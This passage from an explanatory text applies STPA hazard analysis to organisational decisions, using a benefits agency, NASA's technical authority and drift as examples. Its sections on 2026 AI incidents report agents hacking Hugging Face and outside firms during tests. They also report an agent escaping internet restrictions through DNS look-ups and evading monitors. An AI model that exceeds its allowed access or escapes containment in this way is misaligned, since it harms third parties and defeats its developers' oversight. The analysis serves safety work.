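A board nearly always gives some budget, so the amount usually matters more than the "not given" case. Leveson and Thomas allow for this with subcategories of "given" for actions that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction. For the benefits agency, an entry might read "The board pays for ten investigators while the model produces more flags than ten people can check." A budget in the wrong direction would move money from checking flags to producing more of them. In both cases the context includes a quantity that can change during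 the year, so ten investigators may be enough in January and far too few in June even if the board does nothing in between.

A target lets other people decide how to meet it. Suppose the board tells the fraud department to recover 20% more money this year. The staff could train investigators better or flag people on weaker evidence. The target is harmful only in the second case, but someone in the fraud department makes that choice. The analyst then needs two entries, one for the staff who lower the standard of evidence and one for the board that sets the target "while the staff can meet it only by flagging weaker cases". If the analyst writes only the first, the staff appear solely responsible.

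A policy can be safe when the board adopts it and unsafe five years later. An analyst can record this as a policy "applied too long", or treat "revise the policy" as a separate control action and ask when its absence would be dangerous. In the second case, an unsafe control action might be that the board does not revise the rule for flagging claims after the pattern of claims has changed. This option seems better because a revision needs a person to propose it and information to prompt it, and the analyst can check whether both exist. It's hard to say when "too long" begins, since no event marks the day the policy becomes unsafe.

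### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

Leveson describes an attempt to do all this for a real management structure. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the investigators named the safety programme's lack of independence from the shuttle programme's manager as one cause, and recommended an independent technical authority like the one in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. NASA had designed the authority and started setting it up when two teams analysed its risks in parallel. NASA's team used experts who interviewed stakeholders and discussed risks in meetings. A group at MIT used STAMP, without knowing NASA's results.

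NASA's chief engineer held the authority and delegated parts of it to "warrant holders", each responsible for a technical discipline or a system. The MIT group took the safety requirements one by one and traced who was supposed to meet them. One requirement was that NASA must establish, enforce and maintain up-to-date safety standards that protect astronauts, the workforce and the public. Five controllers shared it:

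| Controller | Responsibility for standards |
|---|---|
| Chief engineer | Develop, monitor and maintain technical standards and policy |
| Discipline warrant holders | Recommend which standards to develop or update, and approve those in their own discipline |
| Trusted agents | Represent the warrant holders on standards committees |
| Technical standards programme | Coordinate with the warrant holders when creating or updating standards |
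| Office of Safety and Mission Assurance | Develop general standards for safety, reliability and quality processes |

The group then did a gap analysis, looking for requirements that nobody was responsible for meeting. Engineers could raise technical worries through the warrant holders, but had no defined way to complain about a warrant holder. The plans didn't assign anyone to make sure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions. The chief engineer had to assess the new authority from time to time, but the group thought the authority also needed a way to learn and adjust between assessments.

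The group then applied the four types of unsafe control to decisions and got four general risks. The authority could approve something unsafe. It could be too cautious, forbidding something safe and losing support at NASA. It could take too long to decide. Or it could make good decisions that had too little effect on how engineers built and operated spacecraft. These risks only loosely match the four types in the later handbook. None concerns an action that ends too soon or lasts too long, and Leveson and Thomas would now treat a good decision without effect as a causal scenario.

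The group worked through each controller's responsibilities this way. For the chief engineer's duty to maintain standards, it found that NASA might create no standards, create inadequate ones, let outside pressure weaken them, or leave them unchanged while conditions changed. The warrant holders who decided on waivers (permissions to depart from a requirement) might approve an unsafe one. They might also approve designs without checking them against the safety requirements, until waivers became routine. If they took too long to decide, engineers might start to work around them.

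This last risk is a good find because it shows how a slow safety check can make a system less safe than the rules suggest. Some of the other entries are weak by the handbook's standards. "Approves an unsafe waiver" uses the word "unsafe" instead of giving a context, so a warrant holder can't do much with it. "Approves a waiver when the hazard analysis of the affected part is out of date" would give them something to check. The entry about outside pressure mixes an unsafe action with its cause. The group also defined the hazard as unsafe decision-making that leads to an accident, so an unsafe decision counted as hazardous almost by definition.

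The group also looked for risks that arise when several controllers share a job. NASA was moving some technical standards from the safety office to the new authority while the office kept others, and the plans didn't clearly divide them. The office and the authority might issue conflicting standards, or each might leave a standard to the other.

NASA's own analysis found about 100 risks. The MIT group found about 250, including all of NASA's. Leveson attributes a small part of the difference to the group's wider scope, which also included the NASA administrator, Congress and the White House. For the rest, she writes that there is no way to tell whether NASA's experts missed the additional risks or thought of them and left them out. NASA also had a narrower aim, since it wanted to know what to look at in an upcoming review of the authority.

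The count of 250 risks is weak evidence that STPA works better than a meeting of experts, because it depends on how finely an analyst divides the risks. Leveson notes that many of the 250 were closely related, since people with related jobs generate related entries. The list also contained every risk on NASA's list, which is stronger evidence, although the MIT group made that comparison itself.

A list of 250 risks is also too long for a manager to act on. The group sorted it into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns, and those that ordinary procedures such as inspections could handle. Support for the new authority within NASA was an immediate concern, because the authority would not survive without it. Finding good successors for the warrant holders was a longer-term one. The same researchers simulated how the authority might fare over the years. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and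 Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, by Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, describes the simulation, and a later section discusses it.

### When should a pause end?

The benefits agency is invented, and the NASA analysis covered decisions nobody had yet made. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were real executive decisions, so we can ask how long they lasted.

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. What followed mostly concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

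| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stays on hold. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run. |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run gets around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stops that run. |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. |
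| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training. |

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and an agent got out 23 days later. These dates alone do not show that the pause ended too soon, which would be an example of the fourth type. An analyst would also have to know whether the run of 20 September was one of those OpenAI had paused, whether the gap the agent used already existed on 28 August, and whether a longer pause would have led anyone to find it.

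The analyst also has to decide which pause to assess, because "the first pause" covers several control actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 18 August, describes a two-week pause, a hold on the largest run, and a stop to work in which models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed each workload in that last group to see whether it could resume. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the largest run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. Each suspension had its own start and end, so some may have been long enough while others were not.

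Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. This is a fair reading of what happened in September, but it is a judgement on the upgrades, not on the decision to resume training. Waiting another month might have changed nothing if nobody had thought to test the route the agent used.

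The route was the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent found it could pass questions to a public chatbot through these look-ups. It asked for the capital of France, got the answer, and sent 18 more questions. The visible harm was trivial, but OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The open route was clearly a hazardous state, since the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier. An analyst could therefore write a simpler entry that doesn't depend on the August pause: "OpenAI runs a training task with tools while the training environment has an open route to the internet."

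How that run was stopped is a much clearer case of timing. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that on-call teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a most-serious alert is false. On 20 September, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, the stop came about two hours late. That judgement does not rely on hindsight, because OpenAI had written down the limit beforehand.

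The August announcement contained no comparable limit for the largest run. OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment" (evidence that a model behaves as its developers intend) before going ahead, but an outsider can't tell when there is enough of this evidence. OpenAI set itself two conditions for the September pause. It had to confirm that the gap was closed and carry out further tests in which attackers try to break the system. This defines a pause better, since others can at least ask whether the company met the conditions.

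On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's own count of 11 days. An 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have begun on 20 September, the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after the incident.

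OpenAI concluded from the tests that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than having found no route at all. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported separately in October that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. None of this shows that the second pause was too short either.

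A pause can also be an unsafe action. Anthropic, another developer, had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026. Its reasoning partly concerned what happens if one developer pauses alone. An analyst using STPA would record the unsafe action as "A developer pauses while rivals with weaker safeguards continue". This leads to a hazard for society if those rivals then build the most capable models.

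This is a legitimate entry under "given", but it depends heavily on its context. Somebody has to show that the rivals' safeguards are weaker and that a pause of a few weeks would let them get ahead. Otherwise a developer could use the entry to argue against every pause.

### Unsafe only together, or only years later

Each entry so far covers one decision in one context, but many management decisions that are harmless on their own become dangerous in combination. Suppose a flag at the benefits agency also stops a person's payments unless a caseworker first spots that the flag is wrong. Caseworkers spot 80% of wrong flags, so with 1,000 wrong flags a quarter, 200 people lose payments by mistake. The agency regards more than 700 such cases a quarter as a hazard.

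| | Full review team (spots 80%) | Half the team (spots 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of flags right | 200 | 600 |
| 50% of flags right | 250 | 750 |

The board halves the review team to save money, which alone would bring the number to 600. The head of data switches to a cheaper data source, which lowers the share of correct flags to 50% and alone would bring the number to 250. Together, the two changes bring it to 750. Neither decision is unsafe by itself.

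STPA can represent this because Leveson and Thomas allow earlier actions as part of a context. The analyst can write, for example, "The head of data switches to the cheaper source while the review team is at half strength." But the analyst has to think of combining those two decisions. Ten decisions make 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations of two or more, too many for anyone to go through.

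The NASA analysis contains a partial answer. The MIT group had traced each requirement to everyone who shared responsibility for it, so it could look first for dangerous combinations of decisions among those people. At the benefits agency, this works if the analyst has listed both the board and the head of data under the requirement that people must not lose payments by mistake, but not if everyone sees the data source as a purchasing matter.

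Such combinations don't seem to be rare. In 2023, Leveson, Thomas, Harrington and Rose used STPA to study how American laboratories, hospitals and agencies exchange diagnostic data, and interviewed fifty people involved. According to the summary on MIT's list of publications, they identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios and concluded that the persistent problems arise between the parts of the system, not within them.

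Decisions with slow effects are harder still. If the benefits agency stops training new investigators, little happens until the experienced ones retire, and by then the board may have different members. The context that makes the decision unsafe doesn't exist yet when the board votes. An analyst can write an entry about a future state, but the further away it is, the more such states are possible. It often helps to move the entry to a later decision, which gives somebody a condition to watch for, as in "The board does not restart training when a third of the investigators are within two years of retirement."

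After an accident, the combination that caused it looks obvious. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* that problems of safety culture are very clear in retrospect but hard to see as they emerge, especially for people inside the culture. An analysis done in advance avoids hindsight, but the risk that later causes an accident may not stand out in it. If one of the MIT group's 250 risks had later destroyed a spacecraft, people could easily have pointed to it and said that NASA had been warned, even though it was only one of 250 before the accident.

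Managers can't always excuse a decision by saying that the danger was clear only in hindsight, though. The same researchers thought that NASA knew about the risks behind both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents but failed to deal with them adequately. This judgement was also made afterwards, but an investigator can check it against what people wrote before each launch.

STPA makes the problem worse in one respect, because the true context of a decision can include facts that nobody knew at the time. During the second pause, OpenAI's agents found several flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so the released versions still had the flaw in August. If OpenAI's training environment relied on one of those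 versions on 28 August, an analyst could correctly say that the restart happened in an unsafe context, although no executive at OpenAI could have known that.

Calling an action "unsafe" therefore describes the action without judging the person who took it. Investigators who use CAST, an accident analysis method also based on STAMP, ask why an unsafe action seemed reasonable at the time. An analyst can prepare for that question by noting beside each unsafe action what the controller could have found out before deciding. For example, OpenAI's executives could have asked whether anyone had tested the domain name system as a way out, but they could not have asked about an unknown flaw in Brotli.

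## Explaining why managers and organisations decide unsafely

One unsafe action at the benefits agency is that the board does not suspend the fraud model while fewer than half of its flags are right. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst looks for ways this could happen. The remedy depends on what would stop the board from suspending the model. Telling the members to do it in time wouldn't help much, since they probably want to do that anyway.

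### Five scenarios for one unsafe action

The board could be wrong about how well the model works. Suppose its quarterly report gives the model's "accuracy", meaning the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly. Most claims never get a flag, so accuracy hardly changes when the flags become less reliable. If the share of flags that are correct falls from 60% to 40%, accuracy falls only from 98% to 97%, ignoring any fraud the model misses. The report's numbers are true, but the board concludes that the model is fine. The report should instead give the share of flags that are correct.

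Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a controller can come to hold a wrong belief. The information may be wrong, the controller may misread or ignore correct information, the information may not arrive when the controller needs it, or nobody may produce it. The accuracy report is an example of misreading. Information can also arrive late. If investigators need three months to settle a flag and the result then waits for the next quarterly report, the board could learn of the fall half a year after it began. If nobody adds up the investigators' results, the board has no figure and may assume nothing is wrong.

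The board could also know exactly what has happened and still leave the model on. Suppose the ministry above the agency judges the board by how much money it recovers from fraud. A suspension would lower that figure immediately, while no figure shows how many innocent people the agency has investigated. Better information for the board would not solve this. The ministry would have to judge the board differently, or somebody without a recovery target would need the authority to suspend the model. (Mylius's 2025 study, which a later section covers, deals with a similar conflict between research speed and security.)

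In another scenario, the board votes to suspend the model, but the flags keep coming. The data team switches the model off for new claims, while regional offices keep working through lists they downloaded last month. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume an earlier order took effect, especially when they get no feedback on it. The board may therefore do nothing when bad figures reach its next meeting, because it thinks the model is already suspended and the figures date from before the suspension. The board could prevent this by asking the offices to confirm that they have stopped using the lists.

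Finally, the board's rules may suit a process that no longer exists. A yearly review of the model may have been enough when people filled in their claims by hand and habits changed slowly. If claimants start to use AI assistants, the pattern of claims can change within weeks. A yearly review would then come far too late, even though nobody had broken a rule or made a new decision.

An analyst should also look for combinations of these causes. A board that has to recover more money has little reason to ask for a figure that could force it to suspend the model, so the conflict of goals can leave the wrong belief uncorrected.

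### Stringfellow's guide words

Leveson and Thomas give training, procedures and past experience as examples of what shapes a person's decisions. Analysts need to look for more causes than these when they study a board or a ministry. Stringfellow's *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (2010), an MIT doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, develops a method for finding them.

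She first extended STPA's list of causes to include human and organisational errors, such as ranking goals wrongly or leaving gaps in responsibility. This proved of limited use for organisations that had not yet had an accident, because an analyst who writes "the board ranks its goals wrongly" still hasn't identified what in the board's situation would lead to that error.

Stringfellow therefore went through accident reports from aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine. She marked each inadequate action and collected the circumstances that explained, permitted or encouraged it. She grouped these circumstances until further material produced no new groups, and ended up with nine guide words. When she tried them on other accidents, she used all nine and did not need to add any. The table below applies them to the board's failure to suspend the model.

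| Guide word | What it covers | A question about the board |
|---|---|---|
| History | Past experience, education, cultural norms, habits | Has the model worked for so long that nobody expects it to fail? |
| Pressures | Time, money, politics, incentives | Who would criticise the board for a suspension, and who for leaving the model on? |
| Resources | Staff, money, time | Are there enough caseworkers to select claims by hand? |
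| Safety culture | Values, incident reporting, workarounds | Do investigators get into trouble for reporting bad flags? |
| Tools and interface | Risk assessments, checklists, displays | Does the report show the share of correct flags? |
| Communication | Language, procedures, data | Do the investigators' results reach the board? |
| Training | Preparation for this particular job | Do the members know how the two measures of accuracy differ? |
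| Human cognition | Tolerance for risk, fit between person and task | Will anyone notice a change in a figure that is usually the same? |
| Human physiology | Sleep, fatigue, intoxication | Does the item come up at the end of a long meeting? |

Stringfellow admits that the words overlap, since a tool is also a resource. The overlap does little harm as long as the analyst finds the problem under one of the words.

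In a hazard analysis, the analyst combines each guide word with each of the five things Stringfellow says a controller needs to do its job: goals, a way of deciding, an understanding of the process, an understanding of the rest of the organisation, and coordination with others who control the same process. To combine "goals" with "pressures", for example, the analyst lists the pressures on the board, works out how they could change over time, and checks whether they could lead the board to rank safety below another goal. If they could, the organisation should change something before that happens. With nine guide words, there are 45 combinations for each controller. The analyst also examines the organisation as a whole, including how it assigns duties, divides money, learns from incidents and deals with outsiders.

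Her hospital example shows how much a single unsafe action can have behind it. A short safety screen tells surgeons which patients are at high risk and need an anaesthetist. Some surgeons skip the screen or ignore its result. A hospital could simply tell them to follow the rules, but Stringfellow found several reasons why they did not:

- The screen marks many patients as high-risk whom the surgeons consider low-risk, and the wait for an anaesthetist can be long.
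- The schedule relies on average operating times, although the same type of procedure can take ten minutes or several hours.
- A manager ranks the surgeons every week by how fully they use their operating time. Those at the top get better slots and the nurses they prefer.
- Surgeons often don't hear about later complications, because other doctors or other hospitals treat them.

Stringfellow agrees with the surgeons that the screen is a bad tool. She would take away their power to waive it, but she would also improve it and plan the day so that high-risk patients don't all need an anaesthetist at the same time. Ordering the surgeons to obey the existing screen would not have fixed the screen or the overfull schedule.

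Her main accident case is a US border surveillance drone that crashed within 100 yards of a house in Nogales, Arizona, in 2006. The pilot's console froze, and the pilot switched to a second one without going through the checklist. A control on the second console was set to cut off the fuel. According to Stringfellow, one of the analysts who had already studied the crash used a standard list of 144 human and organisational factors and traced the pilot's mistake to the design of the control stick, but did not look at how the drone had got permission to fly.

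Stringfellow examined why the regulator and the border agency made unsafe decisions about drone flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, had waived its airworthiness requirements and let the border agency certify its own system. The agency had agreed to hire Air Force staff to check the pilots' training, but it never did. Earlier flights on the same route had gone well, the FAA lacked experts on drones, and it did not ask for a risk assessment on its application form. The FAA was also responsible for airspace safety but had no regulatory power over other public agencies. Stringfellow suggested placing FAA staff with security clearance inside those agencies.

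The evidence for some of these explanations is thin. She writes that the FAA felt great political pressure to approve the flights, but also that the official accident report contained little about organisational problems inside the FAA.

The method differs from blaming individuals mainly in that it leads an organisation to change the conditions people work under. If the hospital replaces a surgeon who skips the screen, the new one gets the same schedule and weekly ranking. Blame can also cut off feedback. At GasCo, another company in the thesis, the checklist for investigating accidents mostly led back to "operator error", and many operators feared for their jobs if they reported problems to management.

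A blame-free analysis can become an excuse for senior people. A ministry's target may explain why a board left a bad model running, but it doesn't settle whether the board should be held accountable. A board that is never held accountable also has less reason to act next time. It seems sensible for one person to analyse what happened and another to decide on consequences, so that people can speak to the analyst without fear.

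### When each expects the other to act

The head of data at the benefits agency may think that only the board can suspend the model, while the board expects the head of data to suspend it and report afterwards. Both know that the flags have got worse. Each acts sensibly given what they believe about the other. An analyst who studies them one at a time could easily find nothing wrong, which is why Stringfellow treats a controller's picture of the organisation and the controller's coordination with others as separate topics.

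She gives an example from air traffic control. At the end of a shift, the outgoing controller briefs the incoming one and stays for a few minutes. If a pilot has not yet confirmed an instruction, the outgoing controller may not mention it, because keeping aircraft apart is more urgent, and no display shows which instructions are unconfirmed. The new controller may then assume the pilot is following an instruction the pilot never heard. Staying for a few minutes doesn't reliably help, because neither controller knows what the other is thinking.

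Adding a second check can make this worse. People may take less care when they know someone will check their work, and a checker who only has to tick a box may skip the check when time is short. Stringfellow recommends giving the checker a real task that leaves proof the check was done.

Coordination is harder between companies, which often have no common superior. In the summer of 2026, three AI developers had trouble with the same outside tester. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used a company called Irregular to measure how well their models could carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three reached the internet during such tests and compromised outside organisations. (These cases are separate from OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July.)

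The companies described the cause differently. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and that OpenAI also spoke of a misconfigured testing environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by contrast, says that neither company knew about the open connection, that both could have prevented the incidents, and that Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

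In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company says that all these disclosures go back to the same underlying issue. From its account and Anthropic's, the work on Anthropic's tests was divided roughly as follows:

| Task | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Build the simulated network | Irregular |
| Choose the name of the fictional target company | Irregular |
| Tell the model whether it had internet access | Anthropic |
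| Run the model without its usual safeguards against misuse | Anthropic |
| Check every route to the internet before the test | Either could have done it |
| Watch the logs during the test | Either could have done it |

The last two rows show where coordination failed. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but Irregular had built the network. Neither account names a person or team responsible for making sure the statement was true.

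Anthropic describes the cause as both a misunderstanding between the companies and a misconfiguration, which are different scenarios for an analyst. In a misunderstanding, one side may want a connection for realism while the other assumes the network is sealed, whereas in a misconfiguration both want a sealed network and somebody sets it up wrongly. Irregular calls the internet access unintentional, which fits a misconfiguration better. But it also writes that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it promises to agree on each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers to prevent misunderstandings. Such an agreement would not catch a misconfiguration, but trying to reach the internet from the test machine before each run would catch both problems.

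The other causes in the agency example have counterparts here. Irregular says it usually checks that the names of its fictional companies don't belong to real ones. It missed one that matched a real web domain, and blames a human oversight. It now wants to repeat the check before each run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since Irregular designed the test.

Feedback was also poor. The logs of a cyberattack test are full of suspicious activity even when the test goes well, and Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and it notified Irregular on 27 July. Meta learned of its own case from Irregular. A developer that found the fault probably couldn't know who else had used the same test, so the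 others depended on the tester to warn them.

Irregular may also have been under time pressure. It says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, which can involve thousands of simulations. It does not say that haste caused the error, but an analyst would still want to know who sets the deadline and whether it leaves time to check the network.

Meta's statement may be accurate, but it leaves out what Meta did to check the set-up. An analysis that stopped there would produce requirements only for Irregular. Anthropic's approach is better for prevention because it also produces requirements for Anthropic. But if Anthropic and Irregular both took on every check, each might again count on the other. It would be safer to require one to test the connection and the other to refuse to start until it has seen the result.

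Stringfellow also advises reading the contracts between organisations, because these can create dangerous incentives. She cites a fatal crash of a commuter flight that a smaller airline operated for Continental. Continental paid only for completed flights, which gave the smaller airline a reason not to cancel any. It also left the smaller airline to assess its own pilots' skills. In the Irregular cases, the companies' statements don't show who had a contractual duty to check the connection.

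These are also the companies' own accounts, and each has an interest in how the public divides the blame. In a later post, Anthropic counts four incidents, all in tests by the same partner, and says that METR has agreed to investigate them independently. According to Semafor's source, Irregular has cut off internet access for all models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. This makes the same accident much less likely, but some of the tests will be less realistic.

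### How to deal with 1,200 scenarios

The five scenarios for the benefits agency explain only one unsafe action. Carlucci and colleagues' governance model has 15 controllers. If each had four control actions, and the analyst considered four types of unsafe action and five kinds of cause, there would be 15 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,200 candidate scenarios. The count would be higher still if it included combinations of causes and the different contexts in which an action can be unsafe.

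Only actions with a duration can stop too soon or last too long, so some candidates can be excluded. If half of the 60 control actions are one-off, this removes 30 of the 240 combinations of action and type and leaves 1,050 candidate scenarios. Leveson and Thomas advise double-checking such exclusions, which is especially important with managers. An approval that stays valid until somebody withdraws it can last too long, even though it looks like a one-off action.

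Requiring a link to a hazard removes many more. If only 70 of the remaining 210 combinations lead to a hazard on the analyst's list, 350 candidates are left. When an action seems dangerous but matches no listed hazard, the analyst should check whether the list is missing a hazard before deleting the action.

Grouping scenarios by shared cause shortens the list further. The misleading accuracy figure can explain why the board doesn't suspend the model, why it acts too late, why it lifts a suspension too early, and why it pays for too few investigators. The analyst can write this scenario once and note the four unsafe actions it explains. A single change to the report then addresses that cause for all four actions.

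Analysts can also save work by starting with the actions closest to the harm. Stringfellow analyses accidents in a similar way, starting with the process that went wrong and moving up the control structure only as far as she needs to explain the flaws she finds. At the benefits agency, a hazard analyst would start with the investigators who open a case and the caseworkers who stop a payment, and bring in the board where it helps to explain their actions. However, the analyst may miss a decision at the top that nobody has yet connected with the hazard.

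None of this shows which flaws an organisation should fix first. Stringfellow deliberately doesn't rank them, because an organisation that wants to rule out an accident has to fix every flaw that could lead to it. Few organisations have the resources to do so. They could start with the remedies that address the largest number of unsafe actions, but this count has the same weakness as the count of NASA's risks. The severity of the resulting harm seems a better guide.

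### Where to stop asking why

The misleading report at the benefits agency also has causes. Perhaps the head of data used the accuracy figure because the supplier's software shows it by default. The supplier may show it because buyers use it to compare products, and buyers may do so because procurement law favours numbers that are easy to compare. An analyst could keep tracing causes into the software market or the culture of the civil service.

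Stringfellow lets the engineer judge where to stop the analysis. In her own accident analyses, she continues until she has explained every inadequate action. She concedes that this flexibility leaves room for hindsight bias and for stopping where it is convenient. It is often convenient to stop just below the level of whoever commissioned the analysis, and Stringfellow notes that not all managers see themselves as part of the system.

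An analyst can test a stopping point by imagining the remedy in place and asking whether the unsafe action would still make sense to the person taking it. If the hospital only forbids surgeons to waive the safety screen, the weekly ranking still gives them a reason to rush, so the analyst has to include at least the ranking. Stringfellow goes further and suggests that surgeons might have less crowded schedules if they were not paid per procedure. At the benefits agency, a better report is enough if the board would act on it, but if the ministry's recovery target would still hold the board back, the analyst has to include the target.

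The analyst should also consider who can change the cause. The benefits agency can't rewrite procurement law, but it can demand the share of correct flags in its next contract. Competition may be one reason why AI developers want test results within two or three days. No single developer can end it, but each can agree with its tester on a minimum time for checking the network. A cause that nobody inside the boundary can change still belongs in the record, since a regulator or a parliament may be able to act on it.

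An analysis that stops at "poor safety culture" doesn't tell anyone what to do. Stringfellow criticises an analysis of the Nogales crash for mentioning a culture of workarounds without explaining where it came from. If the border agency had lost its safety staff to budget cuts, for example, retraining the pilots would not have helped. But her own analysis doesn't get much further. She had no evidence about the pressures inside the agency and its contractor, so she recommended investigating both. When evidence is missing, the analyst can at least list the questions somebody needs to answer, such as whether the agency had the money for a safety department.

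## How safety controls weaken over time

A control structure shows who controls what on the day the analyst draws it. Suppose an analyst draws one for the benefits agency in January and finds nothing wrong. By December, the fraud model may produce more flags, two experienced caseworkers may have left, and the board may have stopped asking about wrong flags because it has had a year without bad news. These changes could weaken the agency's controls, but a diagram redrawn in December would have the same boxes and arrows.

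In 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 2,000 people. The Indian government blamed poor maintenance work. Marais and Leveson write in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that the plant had moved over many years into a state in which almost any change from the usual routine could have led to an accident. Safety researchers call this gradual movement towards higher risk "drift". Leveson, Dulac and colleagues add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that if one event had not triggered such an accident, another would have. An analyst therefore also needs to know what makes a control structure change.

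### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured an organisation as moving around in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, it loses so much money that it has to close. Beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can manage. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Inside these boundaries, people try different ways of working. Managers push for cheaper ones and staff look for easier ones, so both tend to move the organisation towards the third boundary. Rasmussen thought that fast technological change, aggressive competition, and changes in regulation and public pressure added to the stress on organisations.

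An organisation usually notices when it gets close to the first two boundaries, because the accounts show losses or the staff complain. The third is much harder to see. If several safeguards protect against the same accident, people can skip one for years without an accident because the others still work. Somebody in another department may be skipping one of those others for equally good reasons.

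Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that safety and performance conflict because organisations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. In her view, the conflict weakens if managers look further ahead. That seems right for the owner of a plant that should run for thirty years, but less so for a manager who expects to change jobs in two years.

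Relaxing a rule is not always drift. A check that has found nothing in five years may be useless, and dropping it may free up time for a better one. But it may also have found nothing because people knew about it and were careful, and the records would look the same in both cases.

### Stocks, flows and loops

System dynamics is a way of simulating how pressures like these affect each other over time. A model contains stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which change them. The agency's backlog of unchecked flags is a stock. If 2,500 flags come in each quarter and caseworkers check 2,400, the backlog grows by 100 a quarter, or 400 a year. Modellers also treat experience, trust and complacency as stocks, although nobody can count them.

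Stocks and flows form two kinds of loop. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, when managers see the backlog, they pay for overtime, and the backlog shrinks. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. If caseworkers do too much overtime, they make mistakes, the mistakes lead to complaints, and the complaints take up time the caseworkers needed for the backlog.

Delays can turn a sensible correction into a new problem. Marais and Leveson give the example of steering a slow-responding ship through a narrow channel. A nervous helmsman thinks the rudder has had no effect, turns it further, and ends up heading for the opposite bank. A board that sees its backlog figures half a year late can overcorrect in the same way when hiring or laying off staff.

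Dulac and colleagues used feedback loops to explain how NASA had drifted towards the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Each time NASA met its launch targets, expectations rose, and so did the pressure to launch. That pressure, along with budget cuts, reduced the work on safety. Fixing problems also made people complacent, which reduced safety work further. Accidents usually take years to follow, so the cuts to safety work seemed harmless and encouraged more cuts. In a simple simulation of these loops, risk rose and fell in cycles, rising unnoticed while the programme seemed to be doing well. The researchers concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when it is most successful.

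NASA's history fits this pattern. According to Marais and Leveson, NASA built one of the best safety programmes of its time after the Apollo launch pad fire of 1967. Nearly two decades later, the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident described a "silent safety program" that had lost some of its effectiveness. NASA reorganised the programme and gave it a more senior head, but many of the same weaknesses were evident again after *Columbia*. This history supports the simulation only mildly, because the simulation's makers knew it when they drew the loops.

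*A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, by Dulac, Owens and colleagues, explains how to combine system dynamics with the control structure. Modellers normally start from a problem and add feedback loops that might explain it. In this method, they start from the control structure and build a small simulation of each controller that affects the hazard, such as Congress or a programme's managers. They test each simulation separately, then connect them along the arrows of the structure. This lets them trace how a budget cut in Congress leads to a shortage of safety staff several levels down. They can also show each simulation to people who do the job it represents and ask whether it behaves realistically.

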